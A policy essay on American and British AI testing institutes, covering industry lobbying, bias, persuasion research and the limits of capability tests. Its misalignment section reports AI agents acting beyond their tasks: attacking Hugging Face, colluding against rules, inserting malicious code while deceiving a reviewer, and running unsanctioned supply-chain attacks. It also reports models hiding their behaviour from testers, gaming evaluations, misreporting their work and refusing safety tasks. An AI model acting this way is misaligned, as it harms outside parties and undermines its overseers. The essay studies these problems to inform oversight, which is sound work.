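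The main evidence for the claim that the companies shaped the policy is that later official texts resemble their submissions. Anthropic encouraged this claim when it wrote that many of the plan's recommendations "reflect" its own, which could mean either that they agree with Anthropic's recommendations or that they derive from them. The table lists the main resemblances alongside their possible earlier sources.

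| Official policy in 2025 | Similar request in March 2025 | Possible earlier source |
|---|---|---|
| The institute as industry's "primary point of contact" (June) | OpenAI's single "front door" | Biden's 2024 memorandum, which gave the institute the same role |
| Voluntary testing agreements (June) | OpenAI, Google and the Frontier Model Forum | The institute's agreements of August 2024 |
| Tests for weapons and cyber risks (June and July) | All four industry submissions, and several think tanks | Biden's 2024 memorandum |
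| Checks for back doors and malign influence in foreign models (June and July) | OpenAI | None in the memorandum's instructions on testing, but DeepSeek's success had alarmed many people by March |
| Removal of DEI and misinformation from NIST's framework (July) | None of the four | Trump's January order and Vance's speech |

The "front door" is weaker evidence of OpenAI's influence than it looks, because the 2024 memorandum had already made the institute the government's primary point of contact with private developers for voluntary testing. OpenAI asked for a more ambitious version of a role that existed on paper, and the Commerce Department then kept the existing role. The checks on foreign models are stronger evidence because they were new, but OpenAI was one of several respondents worried about Chinese models. The Center for a New American Security, for example, proposed that the United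 States release modified Chinese models with the hidden censorship removed.

The last row is evidence against the companies' influence, at least on bias. Trump had condemned ideological bias before anyone replied to the consultation, and NIST sent its new instructions to researchers around the time Anthropic replied. Officials didn't need a company to suggest dropping the subject. Companies may have spoken to them privately before March, but the public documents don't show any of the four asking them to drop it.

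A request the government had reason to refuse is a better test of influence than one it was already inclined to grant. OpenAI's most valuable request was for preemption of state laws, which the Action Plan didn't include. The administration instead proposed withholding AI-related federal funds from states with burdensome AI rules, and Bullock found it hard to identify any significant funding of that kind. Anthropic didn't get the chip controls it wanted either. Both companies had more success with requests the administration had its own reasons to support, such as more energy for data centres, faster federal adoption of AI and tests for weapons risks.

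Most likely, the companies took a list of threats that they and the previous government already used, put it in the new government's language, and left out a subject the new government disliked. They may also have helped persuade officials to keep the institute. Similar wording can't show how much they contributed to the plan, especially when the government had more than 10,000 responses to borrow from. Better evidence could come from drafts of the plan or records of meetings.

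### Whether the security framing saved the institute

In February 2025 it was reasonable to think the institute would not last the year. Fortune (2025) judged it "effectively done for" after reports that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. Biometric Update reported that the institute had lost its director and that the administration had excluded its staff from the Paris summit. These reports describe planned cuts across NIST, not a decision to close the institute, but losing enough staff would have had much the same result.

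Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the June announcement as the survival of the institute's "core mission under a new name". According to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Carson credited support from lawmakers of both parties, industry groups and the public. He thought the focus on security vulnerabilities and model evaluation showed that the administration saw innovation and security as going together. This is close to the view that the security framing saved the institute, though Carson didn't claim that the institute had to drop other subjects to survive. Platformer went further by comparing the security framing to the peanut butter used to hide a dog's pill, which implied that the administration would have rejected the same concerns if they had been presented as safety.

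The most direct criticism of such a bargain came from Britain. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research institute, was "deeply concerned" by the change there, according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. He told Meyer that the narrower approach could leave "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed", although the government had earlier committed to tackling them through its testing institute. Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the change "disappointing", UKTN (2025) reports. AI Now instead saw the testing institute's partnership with a defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning toward the military use of frontier AI, and argued that these systems have weaknesses that could themselves threaten national security. If that is right, a testing institute could become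 too close to the agencies that want to use the models it examines.

In the United States, the Michigan computer scientist Jason Corso compared the administration's policy to a Trojan horse, with an attractive message about American leadership concealing "the dismantling of federal responsibility". He was referring to the cuts to staff and funding, an issue the new name did not resolve. CIO Dive reported in June that proposed budget cuts and the departure of important staff were still causing concern about NIST's capacity.

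The case that the framing saved the institute is stronger in the United States than in Britain. There is no comparable evidence that the British government was about to close its institute, so survival is a poor explanation for why it dropped bias. The American institute was in real danger, and it survived with a job that the administration openly valued. But asking the government to keep the weapons tests didn't require anyone to give up the others. That was necessary only if officials would have closed the institute for continuing any work on discrimination, and the evidence on this is mixed. The January order and the demand for documents containing "harmful bias" suggest that such work would have attracted attacks. But The National (2026) reports that NIST reoriented its consortium to help carry out Trump's Action Plan, and according to FedScoop the renamed consortium has a task group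 on the bias and limitations of generative tools. Some technical work on bias was therefore possible at the same agency under the same president, though nobody writing to the White House in March 2025 could have counted on that.

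## Bias and other societal harms

The case for limiting government testing to national-security risks depends on other bodies dealing with discrimination, harm to chatbot users and mass persuasion. In the United States, those bodies are mostly federal regulators, state governments and the courts. They have legal powers that the testing institute lacks, but they don't have its agreements for early access to models. For some harms, nobody has a clear duty to check whether they are occurring.

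### What other groups asked for in 2025

Some respondents to the February 2025 consultation wanted the government to do more about these harms. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) asked NIST to assess the fairness of AI systems and was also concerned about the government's own use of them. According to Just Security, CDT warned that agencies in a hurry to adopt AI could waste public money on "snake oil" tools, and it wanted them to keep more complete lists of the AI they use. It also proposed an independent outside body to monitor AI in national-security and intelligence work, including at some of the agencies that companies had suggested as testing partners.

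Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology proposed "standard pathways" for people to challenge adverse decisions in which AI played a part. It also recommended protecting whistleblowers at the companies that build the most advanced models.

None of these proposals requires the testing institute itself to look for bias. Other staff at NIST could assess fairness, and being able to appeal helps a rejected job applicant whether or not anyone has tested the model. Someone who wants the institute to test only for national-security risks could accept all the proposals, provided that somebody carried them out.

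### Why context matters

The best argument for leaving these harms to others is that they depend on how people use a model. A hospital might use a language model to rank applicants for nursing jobs. Before release, a tester doesn't know what the hospital will tell the model to look for, who will apply, or whether a recruiter will read every application anyway. The model may show a slight bias in testing but do no harm because the recruiter ignores its ranking, or pass the test and do a lot of harm because the hospital tells it to prefer people who have never taken a career break.

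Auditors, regulators and courts can examine what happened after an AI system was put to use, which the testing institute cannot do with an unreleased model. An auditor can run last year's job applications through a hospital's hiring system and compare the results for men and women. A regulator can demand the hospital's records, and a court can hear both sides and award damages.

The Trump administration has made a similar argument about AI in general. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, the president and people close to him pointed in September 2026 to agencies that can already enforce existing law against AI companies. Business Roundtable made the argument more carefully in 2025, allowing that existing law might have gaps. It wanted officials to look for those gaps and confine any new rules to them.

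OpenAI later proposed that federal experts lead the testing of the most advanced systems, while states continued to experiment in areas "including youth protection" (Lehane, 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). Lehane also listed electricity, the environment and AI education, but not discrimination. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, opposes broad preemption but wants a similar split. He would leave catastrophic risks to the federal government, and children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

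### Chatbots and vulnerable users

Courts and regulators have been most active on harm to people who confide in chatbots. Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.ai, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. She alleged that a chatbot had encouraged him and had failed to intervene when he spoke of suicide. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of the claims to proceed and rejected the argument that free-speech law protected the chatbot's output, according to Law Street Media's *A New Wave of Litigation Over AI Chatbots*. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026 and promised new safety features for users under 18.

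No testing institute could have ordered those features. But they came after a death, and the parties settled before the court decided whether the chatbot had contributed to it.

Six days after the judge issued the settlement order, a lawyer from Garcia's firm asked the federal consumer-protection regulator for its internal assessments of the risk to children. Law Street Media thinks the firm was preparing for later cases, in which such documents could help prove that companies knew of the danger. Results from pre-release tests would help a court for the same reason, so the courts cannot fully replace testing.

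That regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), had begun an inquiry in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and Character Technologies, to explain how they "measure, test, and monitor for negative impacts before and after deployment", especially on children. It used a power meant for broad studies with no specific law-enforcement purpose. This power lets the FTC make a company describe its tests, but the FTC did not ask for early access to any model. More than a year later, it does not appear to have published any findings.

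The FTC has limited capacity and has been wary of a larger role. In April 2026 it had two commissioners instead of five, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told senators that it must "not become the general all-purpose AI regulator", Lima-Strong (2026) reported in *Transcript*. It became more active that autumn, and in October it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Reports of the investigation mostly concern AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems, so it is unclear how far it will cover harm to lonely or suicidal users.

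States have moved faster. On 14 October 2026, eight of them sued OpenAI under their consumer-protection laws, four months after Florida brought the first such case. They allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, encourages dangerous behaviour and has helped users plan violence, according to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026). No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and that it had introduced protections for different age groups, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026).

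The states also want the courts to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models share human values. This is an odd request in a consumer-protection case, and it has little to do with protecting young people. If the federal government is supposed to handle the most advanced systems and the states everyday harms, the states have not accepted that division.

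Besides suing, Texas has passed a law, which took effect in 2026, prohibiting the development of AI that encourages people to kill or harm themselves, according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). The law covers how companies build a model as well as what they do with it afterwards.

None of these actions has yet established how often chatbots harm people. A testing institute could provide part of the answer before release. For example, a tester could play a distressed teenager through several hundred messages and check whether the model's advice gets worse. This test wouldn't show how a real teenager would respond, or how many such conversations take place. The company's usage records could help answer those questions, and regulators and courts can force the company to hand them over.

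This is therefore the best of the three cases for a division of labour, though the other bodies mostly act after harm has occurred. Lehane wants the testing institute to help prevent harm from frontier models, "rather than relying primarily on accountability afterward", but the lawsuits over chatbots provide only that later accountability. If preventing cyberattacks is worth the government's effort, OpenAI needs a further reason why the government shouldn't also run a few tests of how models handle conversations about suicide.

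### Hiring and lending

Discrimination is harder for its victims to notice. Suppose a screening tool rejects a woman who applied for an office job, and the employer tells her that the tool gave weight to continuous employment. This is true and sounds reasonable, but she can't see that the tool marks down career breaks so heavily that it rejects most of the mothers who apply. She knows only her own result, and someone would have to compare hundreds of applicants to discover the pattern.

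The British institute made this kind of comparison when it tested career advice, and it found a large disparity. But the model it tested is now several generations old, and giving advice is different from selecting applicants. The result is a good reason to test current models, but it doesn't show how they treat job or loan applicants.

Colorado came closest to requiring companies to check their systems for bias. Its 2024 AI law, the first comprehensive one in any state, covered systems that play a substantial part in decisions about employment, lending, education and health. It would have required reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Companies that used such systems would have needed a risk-management programme and a yearly impact assessment, and would have had to report to the state's attorney general within 90 days, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You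 Prepared For Is Gone* (2026). The law also encouraged testing by giving companies a defence against the attorney general if they followed a recognised framework, such as NIST's, and had found and fixed the violation through red-teaming, user feedback or their own review.

None of this took effect. Companies had complained that the rules were unworkable and would burden small firms most. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, and the federal government moved to join the case, its first intervention in a suit against a state AI law. President Trump held that state duties on algorithmic discrimination threaten American competitiveness and impose improper "race- and sex-conscious mandates" on developers, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Repeals And Replaces Its AI Act* (2026). On 14 May the governor signed a narrower replacement, which Mondaq thinks was probably a response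 to the pressure.

The new law applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. An employer or lender must tell people when an automated tool materially influences a decision about them. If the decision is unfavourable, it has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the tool played. People can correct inaccurate personal data and ask for a human review, which the company must offer where commercially reasonable. The reviewer needs training and the authority to overrule the tool. Employers must keep records for at least three years, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Law Gets Major Rewrite* (2026).

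These rights are useful and resemble the ways to challenge decisions that the Georgetown centre had proposed. A human reviewer might well help the woman with the career break, but the law no longer requires anyone to compare her with the other applicants. Developers must tell their customers about a tool's shortcomings, which seems to burden a developer that has found a disparity more than one that never looked. The law also no longer includes the defence that rewarded companies for finding and fixing problems.

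Even the new law may not be enforced immediately. Jones Walker reports that a federal court, at the request of both sides, has barred Colorado's attorney general from starting enforcement for a set period, although companies must still comply from January.

Federal regulators could fill the gap, but the FTC has instead moved to limit state laws. In July 2026 it proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's original one wherever the two conflict, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to do this. The proposal also treats bias as political slant, the meaning the administration prefers. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Inquiry into AI ‘Ideological Bias’ Draws First Amendment Objections*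 (2026) reports that Ferguson wanted to hear from the public about "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends".

The laws against discrimination in hiring and lending still apply, and regulators and courts remain the right bodies to judge a particular employer's decisions. But nobody is required to look for discrimination, either in the model before release or in the deployed tool afterwards. The testing institute could narrow this gap by running a standard set of matched job applications on each new model and giving the results to the companies that buy it.

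### What preemption would take away

Critics of a narrow federal remit also fear that Congress will override state AI laws, so that neither level of government deals with these harms. By early December 2026 Congress had not done so. A presidential order of December 2025 created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money from them. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order, the White House request and the FTC's proposal are not statutes.

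The first serious bill of 2026 was a June discussion draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI, while still letting them regulate its use, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). States could still have set rules for how employers use AI hiring tools, but Texas's ban on developing AI that encourages suicide would have been more likely to be overridden.

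The same draft would have required regular audits of large developers' plans for severe risks. It defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or badly hurt over 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion, through a weapon of mass destruction built with a model's help, a cyberattack by a model, or a model acting harmfully without human oversight. A chatbot that contributed to a hundred separate suicides would probably not have met this definition, because the harm came about in a different way. The federal duties would thus have covered much the same risks as the companies' 2025 requests, plus autonomous behaviour.

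The version that the two introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act, leaves states more power. It applies only to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and stops states from adding new duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. States would keep their general laws, their rules for companies that use AI and their protections for minors. In November Trahan proposed to go further and let states keep any law that protects people more than the federal one does, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

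*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats also won both houses of Congress that month. Their win makes sweeping preemption less likely, so the fear that a federal law would override state protections was more reasonable in 2025, when OpenAI made its broad complaint about state bills, than it is now. Some of that fear is still reasonable, because the July wording might forbid states from requiring developers to commission outside audits for bias, which the discrimination case lacks.

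Industry has a fair complaint about relying on states, however. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, points to online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they may collect or keep to do so. He thinks small businesses will suffer most and some services may withdraw from the strictest states. A single federal test for harm to young users, whose results every state could use, would avoid some duplication among states. But federal testing would then have to cover more than most of the industry asked for.

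### Persuasion

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) dropped bias as a focus in 2025, but it evidently still studies some societal effects, including persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has eight authors, five of them from UK AISI, which also supported the research. The other three, and some of the five, work at universities, including Oxford.

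In three of their four experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a political proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically lasting about 14 minutes, with an AI model or a human that tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was an AI or a human. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

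The human persuaders ranged from ordinary members of the public to 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than the unrelated chat did, and the AI models moved it another 4.6 points beyond that. Among people who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

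In the fourth experiment, which measured behaviour, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by about 21p, compared with about 7p for professional fundraisers who had worked for a firm with years of experience with that charity.

The AI models seem to have won by producing more text. They replied almost instantly with nearly 300 words, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the models to human speed and length, the models lost their lead over debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation mattered most, whether or not the claims were true. Participants were almost completely unable to tell which partners were giving them false ones.

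Five to ten months later, the models' influence on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a second donation after about four and a half months. Participants were paid to have a long conversation with a stranger, which most voters would not do. The experiments are strong evidence that AI can persuade people in text better than skilled humans can, but they don't show that it has swung an election or soon will.

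Regulators and courts would probably not have found this out otherwise. Courts rely on someone who knows of an injury to complain, and people who can't recognise a false claim won't complain that it changed their minds. No single conversation would look unlawful either. The effect appears only when somebody randomly assigns thousands of people to different conversation partners and compares the averages.

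This kind of experiment is too slow to run before every release. The four experiments took seven months, and the follow-up came later. Their results suggest a shortcut, since the average number of checkable claims per conversation explained about 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. A tester could count a new model's claims in an afternoon. The relationship may not hold for a model that persuades in some other way, but an institute could at least use the count to decide which models deserve a full trial.

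The American institute could also test persuasion if officials accepted persuasion by a hostile state as a national-security risk, though its present instructions don't mention persuasion. If it never does, less would be lost than if it never tests for discrimination. The British method didn't require classified knowledge or an unreleased model, so a university with enough money could repeat it. But a university studying whether employers' tools reject too many mothers would need records that only the employers have.

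## Misalignment and the limits of capability tests

A university could repeat the British persuasion experiments with publicly available models. It would have more trouble testing whether an unreleased AI agent attacks computer systems that nobody told it to attack. That takes early access to the model, often with its safeguards off, and a simulated network where the agent can do damage without hurting anyone. Government testing institutes already have both because they test whether models can carry out cyberattacks. But in those tests they usually tell the model to attack, so the results can't show what it would do without that instruction.

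### Two models with the same score

Suppose an institute tells two models to break into a simulated company network, and each succeeds in 60 of 100 attempts. If the institute tests only for misuse, it will report that both models could help a criminal about equally.

The institute then gives both models an ordinary job, repairing a fault in an online shop. The quickest repair needs a file from a supplier's computer, which the shop has no permission to enter. In 1,000 runs, model A always reports that it can't get the file. Model B tries to break into the supplier's computer in 20 runs. If customers give B 10,000 such jobs a month and it succeeds as often as it did in the first test, it will attempt about 200 break-ins a month and succeed in about 120 of them, though no customer wanted a break-in.

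The chance that a model breaks in unasked is the chance that it tries multiplied by the chance that it succeeds. A capability test measures only the second. That is still useful, because a model that can't hack won't do much damage by trying. If B succeeded only once in 100 attempts, there would be about two break-ins a month instead of 120. In November 2024 UK AISI published a template for "inability" arguments of this kind, which developers could use to show that a system lacks offensive cyber abilities. So while models were poor hackers, an institute that tested only their capabilities was also checking one limit on the harm from misalignment.

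That limit is now much weaker. In December 2026 UK AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated research company with fairly strong defences, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke in on every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The test was easier than many real attacks, because no security staff were watching the network and a mistake in its setup gave the models a better starting position than UK AISI intended.

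The two Astra models had the same success rate on Zero Energy, although the newer one typically took 15 hours and the older one 43. This result doesn't help a company decide which one it can trust to repair its online shop.

Misuse and misalignment also need partly different defences. In its 2026 account of preparing GPT-6 Astra for release, OpenAI treats malicious users and the model's own unauthorised actions as separate pathways to severe cyber harm. Checking customers' identities might keep a criminal from using a model, but it wouldn't prevent harmful actions by model B, whose customers are honest. A filter that examines what the model is doing could help with both.

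### What the 2025 documents offered

In March 2025, Anthropic asked the government to assess the "uses and misuses" of models, a phrase that implies somebody is using the model for a purpose. The heading of the request referred to testing for "national security capabilities", and Anthropic did not ask for tests of what a model does when its instructions don't call for an attack.

Anthropic expected powerful AI to work independently while "seeking clarification and feedback when needed", as a good employee would. An agent like that would ask before entering the supplier's computer. A propensity test could check whether real agents do so, but Anthropic did not propose one. Its closest proposal was for other agencies to study control over "highly agentic models".

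The AI Action Plan of July 2025, which AGORA reproduces, proposed a research programme on control and interpretability, led by the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, with the testing institute and the National Science Foundation. Control means keeping a system within set limits even if it doesn't behave as its developers hoped. Interpretability is the effort to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings. The plan thus gave the institute some part in work on misalignment. But a research programme can run for years without examining a model that a company is about to release, and the plan directed the institute's evaluations of American frontier models at national-security risks.

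By November 2026, American models had attacked real organisations during tests, but NIST still listed covert malicious behaviour as a concern for the institute only in adversaries' systems.

The institute had begun testing American agents by the summer of 2025, but for a different problem. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that American testers found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have taken over the systems the agent was using. The testers' demonstration worked about half the time. The work was valuable and concerned harm that the user had not asked for. But it assumed a human attacker, so an agent could pass the test and still behave badly when nobody was interfering with it.

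The companies' safety frameworks at the time covered more than their requests to the government did. The version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework then in force tracked "model autonomy" alongside cybersecurity, CBRN threats and persuasion. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy said that once its models could automate enough AI research, the company would have to make a case that it had reduced the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals. Google DeepMind had revised its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025 to address models that might deceive people and undermine human control.

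These frameworks relied heavily on capability thresholds, so they might not have distinguished model A from model B either. But they make it hard to argue that the companies omitted misalignment from their submissions because they hadn't thought of it. A more charitable explanation is that the companies considered it a job for developers, who know how they trained a model and can examine it for months. That fits the argument that government should test where it has special knowledge, but it leaves developers to judge their own products.

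### The July attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber abilities attacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate on its premises for six days: two staff members from METR, which tests AI agents, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them communicated with one another without permission, and about 700 of those took part in the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked. Some recognised that the attack was outside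 their task and joined in anyway.

It makes more sense to treat the attack as one event with 700 participants than as 700 separate failures, because the agents gave one another ideas and assignments, so their decisions weren't independent. These figures also can't establish how likely an OpenAI agent is to join an attack. Dividing 700 by 1,200 gives 58%, but those 1,200 agents had already broken the rule against communicating. Dividing by all the agents launched gives a few percent at most, but many of those agents may never have learned of the attack.

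The attack shows that a large group of agents can turn a hacking test into a real attack that their operators didn't ask for. But these agents were already trying to hack something, and many couldn't finish their tasks honestly, so it doesn't show how often an agent would launch such an attack while answering a company's emails.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, too many to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. Their data also missed a small part of the activity. These limits affect the exact counts more than the conclusion that hundreds of agents took part.

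### The British tests

Two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, a similar but smaller incident occurred at AISI, a British government institute. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), testers ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. They had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters developers use to block cyberattacks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and deceive the reviewer. The reviewer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

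| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Runs are a better basis for a rate than actions, because one agent was responsible for most of the 19 actions. Even the 21% rate for Mythos 5 is less reliable than it looks, since some later agents found and used what an earlier one had left for them. GPT-5.6 Sol had one bad run in 35, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 15%. The same model later failed every attempt on Zero Energy, so a poor score against strong defences doesn't mean a model will leave real targets alone.

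The institute's own choices contributed to the behaviour. The testers hadn't specifically told the agents to leave people on the internet alone, because they thought models with alignment training might not need the instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. But the prompt can't fully explain the behaviour, because agents went beyond the task in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve it properly.

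How the institute discovered this matters to the argument about remit. Its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and the evaluation team then read what the agents had done. The evaluation measured how well agents solved the challenge, so if the staff had looked only at the scores, they could have recorded a good capability result and missed the attempted attack on a public software project.

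UK AISI found no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing, and said it couldn't yet estimate how likely the behaviour was elsewhere. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These incidents make it unlikely that the problem is limited to one badly designed test. But nobody knows how many jobs agents completed without incident over the same period, so the 44 cases can't be used to estimate how often such incidents happen in ordinary use.

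In September the British institute published a test designed to measure the tendency directly, in a simulation where no real system could be harmed. In 29.2% of runs, an unreleased version of GPT-6 Astra went outside the scope of its task and completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its targets by tampering with software they rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The result for GPT-5.5 came from a smaller set of tests.

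The 29.2% rate comes from simulations run with OpenAI's cyber filters off, so it doesn't show how often Astra would attack while doing the jobs people give it. Unclear instructions may also have contributed, because the attacks became only occasional when the testers said that only certain local systems were in scope. The remaining attacks are more worrying, since the model was then breaking a clear rule.

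Astra also often asked for permission before attacking. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. The two older models never asked. An agent can therefore seek clarification, as Anthropic expected a good one to do, and still attack more often than agents that never ask.

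The comparison between the models is better evidence than any single model's figure, but even their order is uncertain. In its own alignment tests, OpenAI found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings could be right, because a model may behave better across many situations and worse in one. A company choosing between them would need to know which kind of situation its work resembles.

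### Was the omission reasonable?

In March 2025 the companies had far less evidence of misalignment than they have now. No swarm of agents had attacked a real company, and the best-known examples were small and artificial, like the trading agent that lied to its manager. A government with few testers could reasonably have put weapons risks first. But there was enough evidence to start planning for the problem, and in August 2024 UK AISI was already working on how to argue that advanced systems were safe from risks of "loss of control and autonomy".

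Anthropic's reasoning also weakens this defence, because the company wanted the government to build testing capacity for systems that didn't exist yet. If the government should have prepared for help with biology that models couldn't yet fully give, it could also have prepared for agents that might not stay within their instructions. Anthropic could reply that it had already measured its models getting better at biology. That justifies putting biology first but doesn't explain why Anthropic left misalignment out of its testing proposal.

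Propensity tests were also immature, and to some extent they still are. In November 2025 UK AISI called tests for misalignment "still nascent" and said that finding out whether a model will misbehave is "a significantly harder scientific problem" than finding out what it can do. Its researchers had placed models in a simulated AI company as research assistants, to see whether the models would sabotage safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of four models, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. The researchers found no confirmed cases of sabotage, although two of the Anthropic models often refused to engage with the safety work.

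It's hard to know how reassuring such a result is. A model prone to sabotage might pass because none of the scenarios triggered it, or because it misbehaves too rarely for the test to catch. Model B, which attacks in 2% of runs, has about a 13% chance of completing 100 runs without attacking. Even 1,000 clean runs would leave open a true rate of up to about 0.3%, or 30 attempted attacks in 10,000 jobs. In a correction to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged more generally that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

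The methods can nevertheless now distinguish some models from others. In April 2026 UK AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6, and was more likely to produce outputs that misrepresented its reasoning. That autumn, about eighteen months after the submissions that left out propensity tests, OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because of results from such tests. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope or on telling users accurately what it had done, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

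An immature method is an odd reason for a measurement agency to stay away. NIST exists partly to develop methods that companies don't yet have. It could have begun with research and delayed publishing results on particular models until it trusted those results.

The biggest threat to propensity tests is that models may notice them. A model that recognises a simulation might behave better because it expects someone to check, or worse because it expects no real harm to follow. Testers can't tell which, and repeating the test doesn't help. The problem seems to be growing. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, according to the OpenAI system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

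A model that suspects it is being tested might fake good behaviour, so a good result on a propensity test is weak evidence, but a bad result is still informative. When Astra attacked targets outside its instructions, it failed to follow those instructions whether or not it suspected a simulation. Capability tests have a related weakness, because a model that recognises one could deliberately do badly. UK AISI tested ten ways of detecting this in 2025. The possibility that a model will recognise a test is therefore a weaker reason to favour capability tests than it first seems, though it probably weakens propensity tests more.

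The companies' defenders can also say that national-security testing already covers misalignment, because loss of control is itself a national-security risk. The official wording of 2025 allows testers to check whether a model breaks into systems without being asked, though it doesn't require them to. But this argument covers only some kinds of misalignment. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it gave users inaccurate accounts of its own work. If an agent falsely reported that it had tested a hospital's payroll software, it could cause a lot of trouble without threatening the country, so testers with a strict security remit might ignore a model's tendency to make such reports.

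These defences support putting weapons tests first in early 2025 and treating propensity results with caution, but they don't justify permanently leaving misalignment to developers. By the summer of 2026, the argument that evidence was thin no longer applied.

### Alignment work at the two institutes

UK AISI kept working on misalignment after the government dropped bias from its remit. In March 2025, a month after it was renamed, the institute set out its approach to technical solutions for "misuse and loss of control". That spring it published a method for evaluating controls on AI agents and a set of tests of whether models can copy themselves without help. By February 2026 a funding programme it runs with partners had chosen its first 60 alignment projects, and total funding had reached £27 million. In October 2026 the institute published a study of why Mythos 5 had attempted its attack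 in July.

The American institute approached the subject through a problem with its own tests. NIST lists a study called *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* among the institute's research. An agent cheats when it passes a test in a way the tester didn't intend, such as finding the answer online instead of working it out. Testers who don't notice may credit the model with an ability it doesn't have.

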